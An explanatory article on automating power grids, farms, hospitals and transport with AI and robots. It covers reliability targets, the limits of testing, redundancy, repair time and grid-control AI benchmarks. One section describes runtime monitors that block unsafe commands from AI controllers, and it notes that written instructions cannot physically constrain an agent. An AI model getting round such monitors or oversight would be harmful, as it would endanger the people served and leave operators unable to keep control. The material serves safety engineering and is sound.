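# Running power grids, farms, hospitals and transport with little human labour: what automation by AI and robots would take

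## What it means to run infrastructure with few people

Critical infrastructure consists of the services whose interruption quickly endangers life or the economy, such as electricity, food supply, hospitals and transport. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses the European Union's list of eleven sectors, which also includes banking, drinking water and space. People keep all these services running by watching instruments, driving vehicles, climbing poles, lifting patients and coming out at night when something breaks.

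Running infrastructure with few people means giving most of the work to autonomous systems without making the service less safe or dependable. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Machines took over some of this work long ago, and AI and robots could take over much more. How much operators can hand over depends on the tasks involved, which job titles describe poorly.

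### Five kinds of work

Routine control is the steady adjusting that keeps a service running on an ordinary day. Grid dispatchers watch the flow of electricity and route it around equipment that needs maintenance, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*. On a dairy farm, someone runs the milking machines. A hospital nurse gives medicines and watches the monitors. A locomotive engineer works the throttle and air brakes while watching speed and air pressure, according to the Bureau's *Railroad Workers*.

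Inspection means finding out what condition things are in, preferably before they fail. Power-line workers use remote monitoring, aerial surveys and customers' reports to decide where to look, then test the suspect equipment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*. The bureau's *Agricultural Workers* lists examining animals for signs of illness or injury among farm workers' duties. Nursing assistants take patients' temperature and blood pressure, and railway staff check the mechanical condition of locomotives.

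Infrastructure also depends on physical handling and repair. Line workers climb poles or go up in bucket trucks to mend cables that may be live. Farm labourers bend and crouch to pick fruit and vegetables. Hospital patients need someone to wash them, turn them in bed and move them into wheelchairs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nursing Assistants and Orderlies* describes these tasks as central to the job. In rail yards, brake operators couple and uncouple the cars.

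Exceptions are events that the routine doesn't cover, such as a transformer failure that threatens to take down other lines, a cow that has trouble calving, a patient who seemed stable at breakfast but is confused by noon, or a car stalled on a level crossing. Here people mostly contribute judgement. They notice that something is odd, work out why, and decide what to do, often with incomplete information.

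Restoration means getting a service running again after it has stopped. After a storm, line crews may travel to the damaged area and work long hours for several days. A farm that has lost power must get water and ventilation to its animals before anything else. When a hospital's computers come back after a failure, staff have to copy paper notes into the records and check that no patient has missed a dose or had one twice. A railway recovering from a derailment must clear and inspect the track, then find trains and crews that have ended up in the wrong places. Restoration requires all the other kinds of work at once, so a staffing plan based on normal running can badly understate the number of people a service needs.

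These kinds of work are not equally easy to automate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics considers rerouting power during an outage a good candidate for automation, and expects modernised control rooms to reduce the need for plant operators. It projects a 4 percent fall in jobs for plant operators, distributors and dispatchers combined between 2025 and 2035, although the number of dispatchers stays roughly level. For power-line workers, it projects growth of 7 percent between 2024 and 2034. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry*, a page in a US database of occupations, shows a similar split across utilities, with control-room jobs declining and jobs repairing lines, substations and wind turbines growing. The bureau attributes the growth in line work largely to new buildings and electric vehicles, which need new lines whether people or robots install them, so the forecast is weak evidence about whether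 a robot could do the job.

### Tasks, sites and whole services

People use the word "automation" for three quite different changes, and a claim about one often passes for a claim about another.

The smallest change is to automate a single task, so that a machine does something a person used to do, though the person may well stay. Locomotive firers used to ride in the cab to watch the track and the instruments, but few American trains still carry them. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, machines took over some of their work, but engineers and conductors absorbed the rest. Trucking will face the same difficulty, because a truck that drives itself does none of the three tasks that O*NET OnLine's *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers* ranks as most important to the job: checking the load's paperwork, checking that the cargo is secure and checking the vehicle.

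A larger change is to leave a site unattended. Many electrical substations, where transformers and switches connect one part of the grid to another, normally have no staff on site. Operators in a distant control centre work the switches, and protective relays cut off a faulty section automatically. Crews still come to inspect, test and repair the equipment. Driverless metros similarly run with nobody in the cab, but controllers watch the line, technicians maintain the trains and track, and somebody has to reach the passengers if a train stops in a tunnel.

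To run the whole service without people, machines would have to do all five kinds of work, including repairing other machines, and restore the service after a failure that had disabled some of them. No national grid or general hospital runs this way. The realistic aim is to reduce the residual labour, the human work that remains after automation, such as supervision, repair and standing by. Some of this labour is new. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects automated tractors and robotic harvesters to shift farm jobs towards equipment operators. It projects that between 2025 and 2035 the number of equipment operators will rise by 9 percent and the number of crop and greenhouse labourers will fall by 2 percent.

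### Who decides, and who takes over

An autonomous system is designed and approved for particular places, weather, loads and situations, which are called its operating conditions. A robot tractor might be safe in a fenced field on a dry day but unsafe on a public road in fog. Any statement about what such a machine can do is incomplete without its operating conditions.

Within those conditions, people can keep more or less control. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the machine takes it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Suppose software works out how to reconnect a district after a fault. With a human in the loop, it proposes a sequence of switching steps and waits for the dispatcher's approval. With a human on the loop, it starts switching, and the dispatcher has to notice a mistake in time to stop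 it. A supervisor is the person responsible for watching or helping one or more autonomous systems.

Sharma and Pursiainen add an arrangement at each end of this range. Full automation, with the human out of the loop, suits actions such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds, where a person would be too slow. For crises, they recommend a human in command, who sets the goals, the limits and the points at which the machine must refer a decision to a person. They would make human approval the default in hospitals. Routine farm work and transport would need only supervision, except where an error could do serious harm, which would require approval. They base these recommendations on standards and crisis research and ran no trials of their own. They expect one system to switch between arrangements as circumstances change.

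Two industries have turned such distinctions into numbered levels. For road vehicles, the engineering body SAE International defines levels 0 to 5. At level 2 the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. A level 4 vehicle can bring itself to a safe stop without help, but it drives itself only in the conditions it was designed for. Level 5 removes that restriction. Metros have grades from 0 to 4. A grade 2 train largely drives itself with a driver in the cab, a grade 3 train carries an attendant instead, and a grade 4 train needs no staff on board. Both scales concern the work of driving and don't measure how many people the service employs.

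People can also help machines from a distance, through remote assistance or teleoperation. In remote assistance, a person gives advice or permission to a machine that keeps control of its own movements. If a fallen branch blocks a driverless car, for example, a remote assistant might confirm that it may cross the centre line, and the car does the steering. In teleoperation, the distant person controls the movements directly. This needs a far better communications link, and usually the operator's full attention, because late steering commands can cause a crash, whereas advice can arrive a few seconds late without much harm.

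A system's fallback is what it does, and who takes over, when the automation cannot continue. Stopping is usually an adequate fallback for a tractor in a field, but not for a hospital ventilator or a power grid.

Most of these terms were developed to describe machines that move or switch something. A language-model agent is a newer kind of system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. It is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. An agent at a utility might read a fault report, find the relevant drawings, order a part and draft a work schedule, but a person or robot would still have to fit the part.

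### Who does the work today

Official US statistics give a rough picture of the present workforce. The figures for truck drivers, bus drivers and nurses come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*, *Bus Drivers* and *Registered Nurses*. The other rows draw on the bureau's occupational profiles named above.

| Sector | Occupation | US jobs | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
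| Grid | Power plant operators, distributors and dispatchers | 43,700 | 2025 |
| Grid | Power-line installers and repairers | 127,400 | 2024 |
| Hospitals and other care | Registered nurses (59% in hospitals) | 3,391,000 | 2024 |
| Hospitals and other care | Nursing assistants and orderlies (about a third in hospitals) | 1,558,700 | 2025 |
| Farms | Agricultural workers | 831,900 | 2025 |
| Transport | Heavy truck drivers | 2,235,100 | 2024 |
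| Transport | Bus drivers | 546,100 | 2024 |
| Transport | Railroad train and yard workers | 80,500 | 2025 |

The table is incomplete in several places. Hospitals employed about 5.77 million people in July 2026, according to a preliminary count in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hospitals*, and many of them are neither nurses nor nursing assistants. In 2025, hospitals employed about 151,000 laboratory technologists. The bureau counted about 152,000 rail transportation employees in early 2026, including people who repair railcars and maintain track.

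Farm labour is the hardest to count. The row for agricultural workers leaves out farmers and ranchers, whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats as a separate occupation. The bureau's main survey of employers, *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), excludes most of agriculture and all of the self-employed. The census of agriculture counts more farm operators than other sources do. The Congressional Research Service (2025) suggests this is because the census includes hobby farmers and people with other jobs.

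Ignoring the difference in years, the rows add up to about 8.8 million jobs. Only the first row is largely control-room work, and it makes up half of one percent of the total. It includes 8,600 distributors and dispatchers, and the country has about fifteen power-line workers for each of them. The other jobs are mostly at bedsides, in fields, on roads and along tracks. Few of these people could work from home. For example, employers routinely allow telework for 1.1 percent of registered nurses, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered nurses* fact sheet.

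Most of the work is physical and spread across many sites, so better control-room software would leave most of it unchanged. Head counts somewhat overstate the physical share because they count jobs rather than hours. A nurse's job, for example, also includes writing up observations, planning care and explaining treatment to families, and software could shorten some of that work.

### Why automate, and what could go wrong

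Employers and governments give several reasons for wanting fewer people in these jobs, including a shortage of workers. The United States had 21,200 fewer school bus drivers in August 2025 than in August 2019, a drop of 9.5 percent, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *The school bus driver shortage has improved slightly*. This drop does not by itself prove a shortage, since falling enrolment also reduces the need for drivers. About half of all schoolchildren ride these buses, and they can miss school when a route doesn't run.

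Staffing one control-room seat day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. At the 2025 median wage of $105,080 for plant operators and dispatchers, that seat costs about $441,000 a year in pay alone.

Much of the work is also dangerous. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 626 deaths at work in truck transportation in 2023 and 578 in 2024. Line workers risk electrocution and falls. Nursing assistants and orderlies have one of the highest injury and illness rates of any occupation, according to the Bureau, partly because they move patients so often. Another reason to automate is that a service that needs fewer people on site can keep running during an epidemic, when many of its staff are ill or in quarantine.

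Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems cope with the kinds of variation found in their training data but struggle with unexpected events, and that a small error in tightly connected infrastructure can spread far beyond where it began. They also warn that a stream of alerts can overwhelm the remaining staff, and that responsibility becomes unclear when designers, owners, operators and software all contribute to a decision.

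Another worry is de-skilling, in which people lose the ability to do a task after a machine has done it for some time. Staff who seldom run a service by hand may be unable to do so when the automation stops. The danger is greater if every hospital or substation relies on the same supplier, network or software update, because a single fault can then disable many of them together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

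Nurses give emotional support as well as medicine, and nursing assistants often get to know residents who stay for months or years. If robots replaced these staff, some patients and families would consider the loss of that company a loss of care, even if the robots never failed and lifted patients well.

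## Setting a reliability target and showing that it is met

Before an operator withdraws staff, somebody has to decide how often the service may fail, and the operator then needs evidence that the automated service will meet that limit. For the most dangerous failures, finding this evidence is much harder than setting the limit.

### Choosing a tolerable failure rate

One way to set a reliability target is to compare the machine with the people it would replace. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of surgery, where human error is common enough that a moderately dependable robot could still reduce the risk. The comparison is less useful where one software fault could do more damage than any one person's mistake. For example, a fault in software that every grid control centre runs could cut off power to a whole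 country, rather than the single district a dispatcher might cut off by mistake.

Another approach is to ask how much risk people should have to bear. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive wrote for inspectors of hazardous chemical sites and has since withdrawn, sorts risks into three bands. Operators must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. A broadly acceptable risk needs little beyond up-to-date good practice. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. By this reasoning, a utility that wants to withdraw its night crew would have to show that keeping the crew costs grossly more than the accidents it prevents.

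A target also needs a measure that suits the system. Littlewood and Strigini suggest failures per hour for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, such as a program that balances a grid. They suggest the probability of failure on demand for a safety system that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as a relay that cuts off a faulty line. They suggest availability, the share of time the service works, where the harm grows with the length of an outage.

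Many industries write such targets as safety integrity levels, or SILs, which come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The level reflects how much a separate safety system must reduce the risk from the equipment it protects. O’Sullivan, in *Safety integrity levels*, gives these ranges:

| Level | Failures when called on | Failures in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
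| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

Suppose an unattended grain dryer overheats once every two years and would start a fire each time if a cut-off switch didn't work. If the farm can tolerate one such fire in 1,000 years, the switch may fail no more than once in 500 demands, which puts it in SIL 2. A team without such figures can choose the level from a chart, based on how bad the accident would be, how often people are exposed, whether they could get out of the way and how likely the event is. Removing staff changes several of these factors at once, because fewer people are near the dryer when it catches fire but nobody is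 there to smell smoke.

Aviation has the best-known target, one catastrophic failure of each kind in a billion flight hours. *AC 25.1309-1B*, a circular the US Federal Aviation Administration issued with a 2024 rule change, traces the figure to British officials who worked on Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore allowed all the systems together one severe accident per 10 million hours. The officials then assumed an aircraft had no more than 100 kinds of system failure that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion hours.

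Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 1 in 10 chance of suffering a given kind of failure at least once in 30 years. The FAA allows less severe failures to happen more often. A failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people may occur about once in 10 million hours. The FAA also requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Similarly, the N-1 criterion requires a power grid to keep working after the loss of any single line, generator or other component.

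### What testing can show

The most direct evidence comes from running the system and counting its failures. If failures happen at random at an average rate r, the chance of seeing none over an exposure T, measured in hours, miles or demands, is e^(−rT). This chance falls to 5 percent when rT is about 3, so after an exposure T without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/T.

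To show that it matches a human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a driverless car would have to drive 250 million miles without a death (3 divided by the rate). Waymo, which runs a large fleet of driverless taxis, took years to approach that distance. The human rate is also falling. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that it was 1.19 in 2024 and 1.10 in 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic*, 2026). Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports the agency's figure for the first half of 2026 as 1.02, which raises the distance to about 290 million miles.

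A car as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test. On average, three people would die over the 250 million miles, so the car would have only a 5 percent chance of finishing with no deaths. It would have to be more than four times as safe as human drivers to have an even chance. One death would raise the required distance to about 395 million miles. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a test that counted them would produce a result sooner, but a car that causes fewer injuries does not necessarily cause fewer deaths.

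The aviation target is much harder to verify by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one such computer would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. If they tested 10,000 at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

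Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure rate dropped from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent as its first six bugs were found and fixed. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The easiest bugs to find appear first. Littlewood and Strigini mention some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

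Littlewood and Strigini also conclude that an observer with no prior opinion of a program, after seeing it run for t hours without failure, should give it a 50:50 chance of running another t hours without failure. An AI dispatcher that has gone a year without a serious error has, on that evidence alone, an even chance of going another year without one.

These results apply only to the version of the program that was tested, working in conditions like those of the test. An attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much harm a bad repair could do. Strictly speaking, then, evidence from before an update doesn't count towards the new version. If a supplier updates an AI controller every month, each machine can provide at most a month of evidence about any one version.

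### Simulation and staged release

Simulation can provide far more test hours than real operation, and it helps most with systems that make decisions infrequently. Butler and Finelli's flight computer reads new inputs ten times a second. For a program that makes one decision a day, meeting the same target would take only about 16 months of testing if each test lasted a tenth of a second. A program that plans irrigation is therefore a better candidate for exhaustive simulation than one that steadies a grid. Butler and Finelli warn that programs that run less often usually need longer for each test, and that someone or something must also check every answer.

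In a follow-up almost two decades later, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is now whether the test set-up can be trusted. For example, if a simulated field never contains children hiding in the maize, even a billion simulated hours won't show how a machine would respond to them.

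Staged release gathers evidence from real use while limiting the damage from failures. An operator might start with 50 robot tractors in fenced fields, each working 500 hours in a season. If none has a serious failure in those 25,000 hours, the 3/T rule puts the failure rate below about one in 8,300 hours. If the operator then runs 500 tractors the next season, they will work ten times as many hours. With no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives them only a 1 in 11 chance of finishing that season without a serious failure. The operator should therefore expect failures and begin where they would do the least harm.

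Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that allowing a looser target early in a system's life is a social and political decision about acceptable risk. People near the first automated tractors bear more risk than people near the same model once it is proven. Engineers can estimate the difference, but they have no special authority to decide whether it is fair.

### Redundancy and shared causes

Engineers often try to meet a strict target by combining less reliable parts. Suppose a machine has two shutdown channels, either of which can stop it safely, and each fails once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail once in 100 million demands (10,000 × 10,000).

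Suppose that 5 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a bad software update. Both channels would then fail together about once in 200,000 demands, which is about 500 times the rate from the first calculation. The remaining failures coincide too rarely to add much to that total. A third channel with the same weakness would barely help, because the bad update would disable it too. Separating the channels would help more, since cutting the shared part from 5 percent to 1 percent would make joint failures about five times rarer.

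Separate power supplies and casings can make hardware failures nearly independent. Software failures are harder to make independent, even when different teams write each version. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, but versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder to handle, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. AI controllers that learn from similar data could also fail on the same inputs.

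Testing may not reveal a fault that redundant versions share. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together only about once in several billion hours. If a shared fault makes them fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and most likely never see it. The FAA guards against this by counting failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two channels with an unexamined common cause would then break the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

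### Guarding a complex controller with a simple one

Instead of two similar controllers, engineers can pair a complex one with a much simpler one. A runtime monitor is a simple, well-tested program that blocks or replaces unsafe commands from a more complex controller. The complex controller can be an AI system that nobody knows how to prove safe. For a robot tractor that must not hit anything, the arrangement could work like this:

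1. Engineers measure the worst braking they expect on any ground where the tractor has approval to work, say 2 metres per second lost each second. They write a short braking program and prove that it stops the tractor within the calculated distance.
2. Several times a second, the AI controller proposes a speed and a direction.
3. Before the command reaches the motor, the monitor works out how far the tractor would go if it obeyed and then had to stop. Allowing half a second for the brakes to respond and half a metre for sensor error, the answer is 4.25 metres at 3 metres per second and 9.25 metres at 5 metres per second.
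4. The monitor compares this distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle. With 7 metres clear, it lets the tractor go at 3 metres per second but not at 5.
5. If the command is unsafe, the monitor substitutes a lower speed or applies the brakes, and alerts the supervisor.

The proof covers the monitor, the braking program and the physics of stopping, so it holds whatever the AI does. O'Sullivan describes a similar separation in factories, where the safety system has its own sensors, logic and switches, separate from the everyday controls.

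The proof also holds only if the sensors detect the obstacle, and they may miss a person lying in tall wheat. If the monitor and the AI use the same camera, mud on the lens can blind both. The tractor needs more room on ice than the engineers allowed, and it may also need more if a person or an animal runs towards it.

A monitor enforces only the limits its designers thought to include. The tractor could keep to a safe speed and still spray weedkiller on the wrong field. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Waymo recall over software that could let its cars pass stopped school buses. A check on stopping distance alone would not have prevented them from doing so. A monitor that only blocks commands also cannot help when the danger comes from doing nothing, as when a ventilator should be giving a patient more oxygen. A fallback that keeps such a service running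 is harder to design and prove than one that stops it.

Language-model agents add another difficulty because their actions are so varied. A written instruction not to overload a power line does not physically prevent an agent from doing so. Dai and colleagues argue that such instructions are not enforceable constraints, and that hard limits such as capacity must hold throughout an operation, not only at its end. A monitor could enforce the line's limit by calculating the flow before each switching step. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputing, and communication networks, and found that developers in all four fields had made limited use of formal proof and runtime monitoring together.

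### Repair time

Slower repairs can make a service less reliable even if its machines stay the same. A device that runs for 1,000 hours on average between failures and takes 2 hours to repair is down for 2 hours in every 1,002, or 0.2 percent of the time. If the operator cuts its crews and repair takes 12 hours, the device is down for 12 hours in every 1,012, or 1.2 percent. Yearly downtime rises from about 17 hours to about 104. To return to 0.2 percent without hiring anyone, the operator would need a device that runs for 6,000 hours on average between failures.

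Slow repair does even more damage where a service relies on a backup, because the second device has longer to fail while the first is down. Suppose two of these devices fail independently and each has its own technician. With 2-hour repairs, both are down together for about 2 minutes a year. With 12-hour repairs, they are down together for about 74 minutes, 35 times as long. This shared downtime is longer still if one technician has to look after both devices.

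Cutting inspections has a similar effect on equipment that stands idle. A backup generator can break without anyone noticing until the next test or blackout. If this happens once in 100,000 hours on average, monthly testing leaves a 0.4 percent chance that the generator is already broken when a hospital needs it, and yearly testing leaves about a 4 percent chance. Remote sensors can find some of these faults without a visit, but a person or machine still has to repair the generator.

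Two systems with the same average downtime can cause different amounts of harm, depending on how long each outage lasts. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that in air traffic control, rare long outages are probably less dangerous than frequent short ones. The opposite could be true for a hospital whose batteries last an hour, so its target should limit the length of any single outage as well as the total downtime per year.

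### Making the safety case

No single kind of evidence is strong enough for the strictest targets, so operators combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the robot tractor, the main claim might be that in fenced fields it will injure someone less than once in a million working hours. Supporting claims would be that the braking program works, that the sensors can detect a person in a tall crop, and that a mechanic tests the brakes every week. Each claim needs its own proof, trial or maintenance record. If the sensor trial is flawed, it is then clear which claim has lost its support.

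Operators of Britain's most hazardous chemical sites must make this kind of argument in a safety report. According to HSE, if a risk falls in the middle band, they must explain what more they could do to reduce it and why they have not done so.

Combining a developer's track record with test results helps only a little. Suppose a company's development method has produced ten systems and all ten met their targets. With no other information, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. That probability is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, and a long failure-free test raises it only modestly. Mathematical proofs have a different limit, because they apply to a description of the machine and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

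Engineers disagree about what to do in this position. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that some respected practitioners regarded numerical claims about design faults as self-delusion, while others used the impossibility of proving such numbers to defend standards that require only good working practices. Littlewood and Strigini reject both views and want engineers to state how confident they are in each claim, even if their confidence is low. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where it is possible, a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

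There is good reason to include doubts in the safety case. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses supporting very low accident rates often turn out to be wrong, though not through dishonesty. An operator should therefore compare the safety case with the service's actual record and be ready to restore staff if the two disagree.

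Dai and colleagues propose rules for deciding when an AI system may do more by itself. Under these rules, the system must stay within hard limits, cope with unfamiliar conditions, and leave records that people can inspect. People must be able to detect its failures and recover from them. The operator may give the system more autonomy only when each of these properties has a measurable signal, a response fixed in advance, and a named person who takes charge if that response is not enough. The article is conceptual, so the rules still need testing in working services.

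For the tractor, the signal might be how often the monitor brakes. If it brakes more than twice in an hour, the fixed response could be to halve the speed limit. A duty engineer would take over if the braking continued.

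## Running the power grid from the control room

Power stations must generate electricity at almost exactly the rate customers use it, and machines have long handled the fastest parts of this balancing. People in control rooms still make most of the decisions that allow minutes, hours or days for thought. A grid company could withdraw these people only once AI could make the slower decisions well.

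### From milliseconds to days

The fastest controls protect equipment. When a branch falls across a line, the current surges, and a protective relay triggers a circuit breaker to disconnect the line without human approval, usually within about a tenth of a second. Engineers choose the relay's settings months or years earlier, and a bad setting may go unnoticed until a real emergency.

Frequency control is automatic and works over seconds. European grids run at 50 hertz, so the current completes 50 cycles a second. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down slightly and the frequency drops. Other stations respond by raising their output within seconds, and a central program then adjusts their targets over the next few minutes until the frequency is back at 50. If the frequency keeps dropping, relays automatically disconnect whole districts (load shedding) to save the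 rest of the grid.

Dispatch, the choice of which power stations run and how much power they produce, works over minutes. In many grids, software recalculates the cheapest safe combination every five minutes or so and sends targets to the plants. Operators handle what the software leaves out. They call a plant that has failed to start, agree a change in flows with a neighbouring country, or relieve a congested line by switching equipment so that power takes another route. According to *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), operators choose these switching actions by hand from past experience because no known method can find the best arrangement of a large grid in a practical time.

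Outage planners work days or weeks ahead, deciding when a line can come out of service for maintenance and which power stations must run the next day even if cheaper ones are available. They rely on simulations but make the decisions themselves, and a poor choice can leave that day's operators with few options.

### The N-1 criterion

Much of this slower work is keeping the grid within the N-1 criterion, the rule that it must keep working after losing any single component. Suppose three identical lines supply a city, and each can safely carry 100 megawatts (MW). On a hot afternoon the city draws 240 MW, or 80 MW per line. No line is overloaded, but the grid already breaks the rule, because if one line failed, the other two would have to carry 120 MW each. They would heat up and sag, and relays might disconnect them too, leaving the city without power.

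To obey the rule, the operator must bring the total down to 200 MW before a line fails, for instance by paying a power station inside the city to generate the other 40 MW. If a line then fails, the remaining two carry 100 MW each and the city keeps its power. But losing another would overload the last one, so the operator must cut the flow again, to 100 MW, typically within about half an hour. The same 100 MW limit applies when a planner takes one line out for maintenance, so planners prefer to do it in mild weather.

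Computers already check the rule every few minutes by simulating the loss of each component in turn. There are many more cases to check if two components can fail together. A grid with 46 lines has 46 possible single-line failures but 1,035 possible pairs. Deciding how to respond to a dangerous case is harder than finding one, and researchers have spent years trying to teach AI to make that decision.

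### Learning to run a simulated grid

From 2019 to 2023, a yearly competition called Learning to Run a Power Network challenged programmers to build agents that could keep a simulated grid running. The simulator came from RTE, the company that operates France's transmission grid. A typical test covers about a month in five-minute steps. At each step the agent receives the state of the grid, including the load on every line, and may disconnect or reconnect a line or rearrange the connections inside a substation. Some lines go out for maintenance, and in harder versions a simulated opponent disconnects others without warning. The test ends when the grid splits into pieces or can't meet demand. The agent's survival score is the share of the month it completes.

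In August 2026, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, reported on an agent modelled on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go. It works roughly like this:

1. While every line is below a threshold, set at 98 percent of capacity in the basic version, the agent does nothing.
2. When a line passes the threshold, the agent runs up to 250 simulations of different switching actions and what would follow from each.
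3. It favours the action that leads to the longest survival in these simulations.
4. A neural network trains on those choices, so that it can pick good actions in similar situations later.

On a test grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, the best version kept the grid running for 98.43 percent of the month on average. An agent that never acted managed 10.5 percent, or about three days. The strongest competitor, which reacts to the present state without looking ahead, managed 91.8 percent. The best version was rewarded only for each step the grid kept running. More elaborate rewards, which also counted costs or spare capacity, slowed training and lowered the score.

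The agent's search mattered more than its learning. When Zetto and colleagues removed the neural network's guidance from the search, the agent performed almost as well and needed less training. Programs that use hand-written rules and no learning have also finished in the top three of several competitions. A grid company that wanted such an agent would therefore need, above all, a fast and accurate simulator of its own grid.

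A survival score of 98.43 percent would be alarming in a real control room, because a score that close to 100 can still mean more blackouts than any country would accept. The score stops counting at the first collapse, so if collapses came halfway through the month on average, about 3 percent of months would have a blackout, or one every two and a half years. The test grid is under unusual strain, so this rate is not a forecast for a real grid.

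Larger grids are much harder to run. Marchesini and colleagues tested standard learning algorithms on several of them, with a limit of 48 hours of computing. On a grid with 14 substations, the best algorithm kept the grid running for 99 percent of the month, helped by a built-in rule to do nothing while lines were below 95 percent of capacity. On a grid with 36 substations and an opponent, the best algorithm managed 29 percent. On two versions of a grid with 118 substations, the best results were 19 and 28 percent. These were the easiest settings, in which the agent chose from 50 preselected switching actions. A single substation in the larger grids can have more than 65,000 possible arrangements.

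Even on the smallest grid, an agent penalised during training for breaking safety limits kept the grid running for less time and overloaded lines more severely than agents trained without the penalty. For now, enforcing such limits with a separate runtime monitor seems safer than relying on an agent to learn them.

Better algorithms would probably do better on the larger grids, and an AlphaZero-style agent won the 2022 competition. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could run a real grid. As Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge, real transmission grids can have thousands of connection points, the test data are synthetic, and a random opponent doesn't test every failure that the N-1 criterion covers. Operators also can't rearrange real substations as freely as the simulator allows. The simulator moves in five-minute steps, so a collapse as fast as the worst European blackout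 of recent decades, which took less than 90 seconds, could happen between two of the agent's actions.

### Language models as grid engineers

In addition to switching, grid companies need engineers to run simulations, read fault reports and work out which failures deserve attention. Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether language-model agents can do this engineering work.

In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) gave agents a model grid with 46 lines and asked for the 20 worst of the 1,035 possible failures of two lines at once. Each agent could simulate only 80 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 30 percent of the worst 20 on average, and its results varied widely from case to case. A simple rule that starts with the lines already carrying the most power found 52 percent. GPT-5.5 had a tool that produced the same ranking, so it could have matched the rule by working down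 the list. None of the language models tried to reduce the danger, although they had a tool for changing the power stations' output. The simulation also left out voltage, so it could not have revealed voltage problems, which a real engineer's report would have to cover.

Agents did much better when their instructions spelled out the steps or left them few choices. For *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) gave a computer model of a solar farm such bad control settings that it failed all eight quality tests. An agent had five attempts to fix it and could change only four settings. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 repaired the model in all ten runs, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in nine.

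In a second task, agents followed seven written steps to pick the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulate them and test remedies. GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, and Haiku 4.5 in seven. A small open model, Qwen 7B, never managed to operate the simulator. The successful models typically took 6 to 12 minutes, which is quick for a planning study but far too slow for an emergency that lasts seconds.

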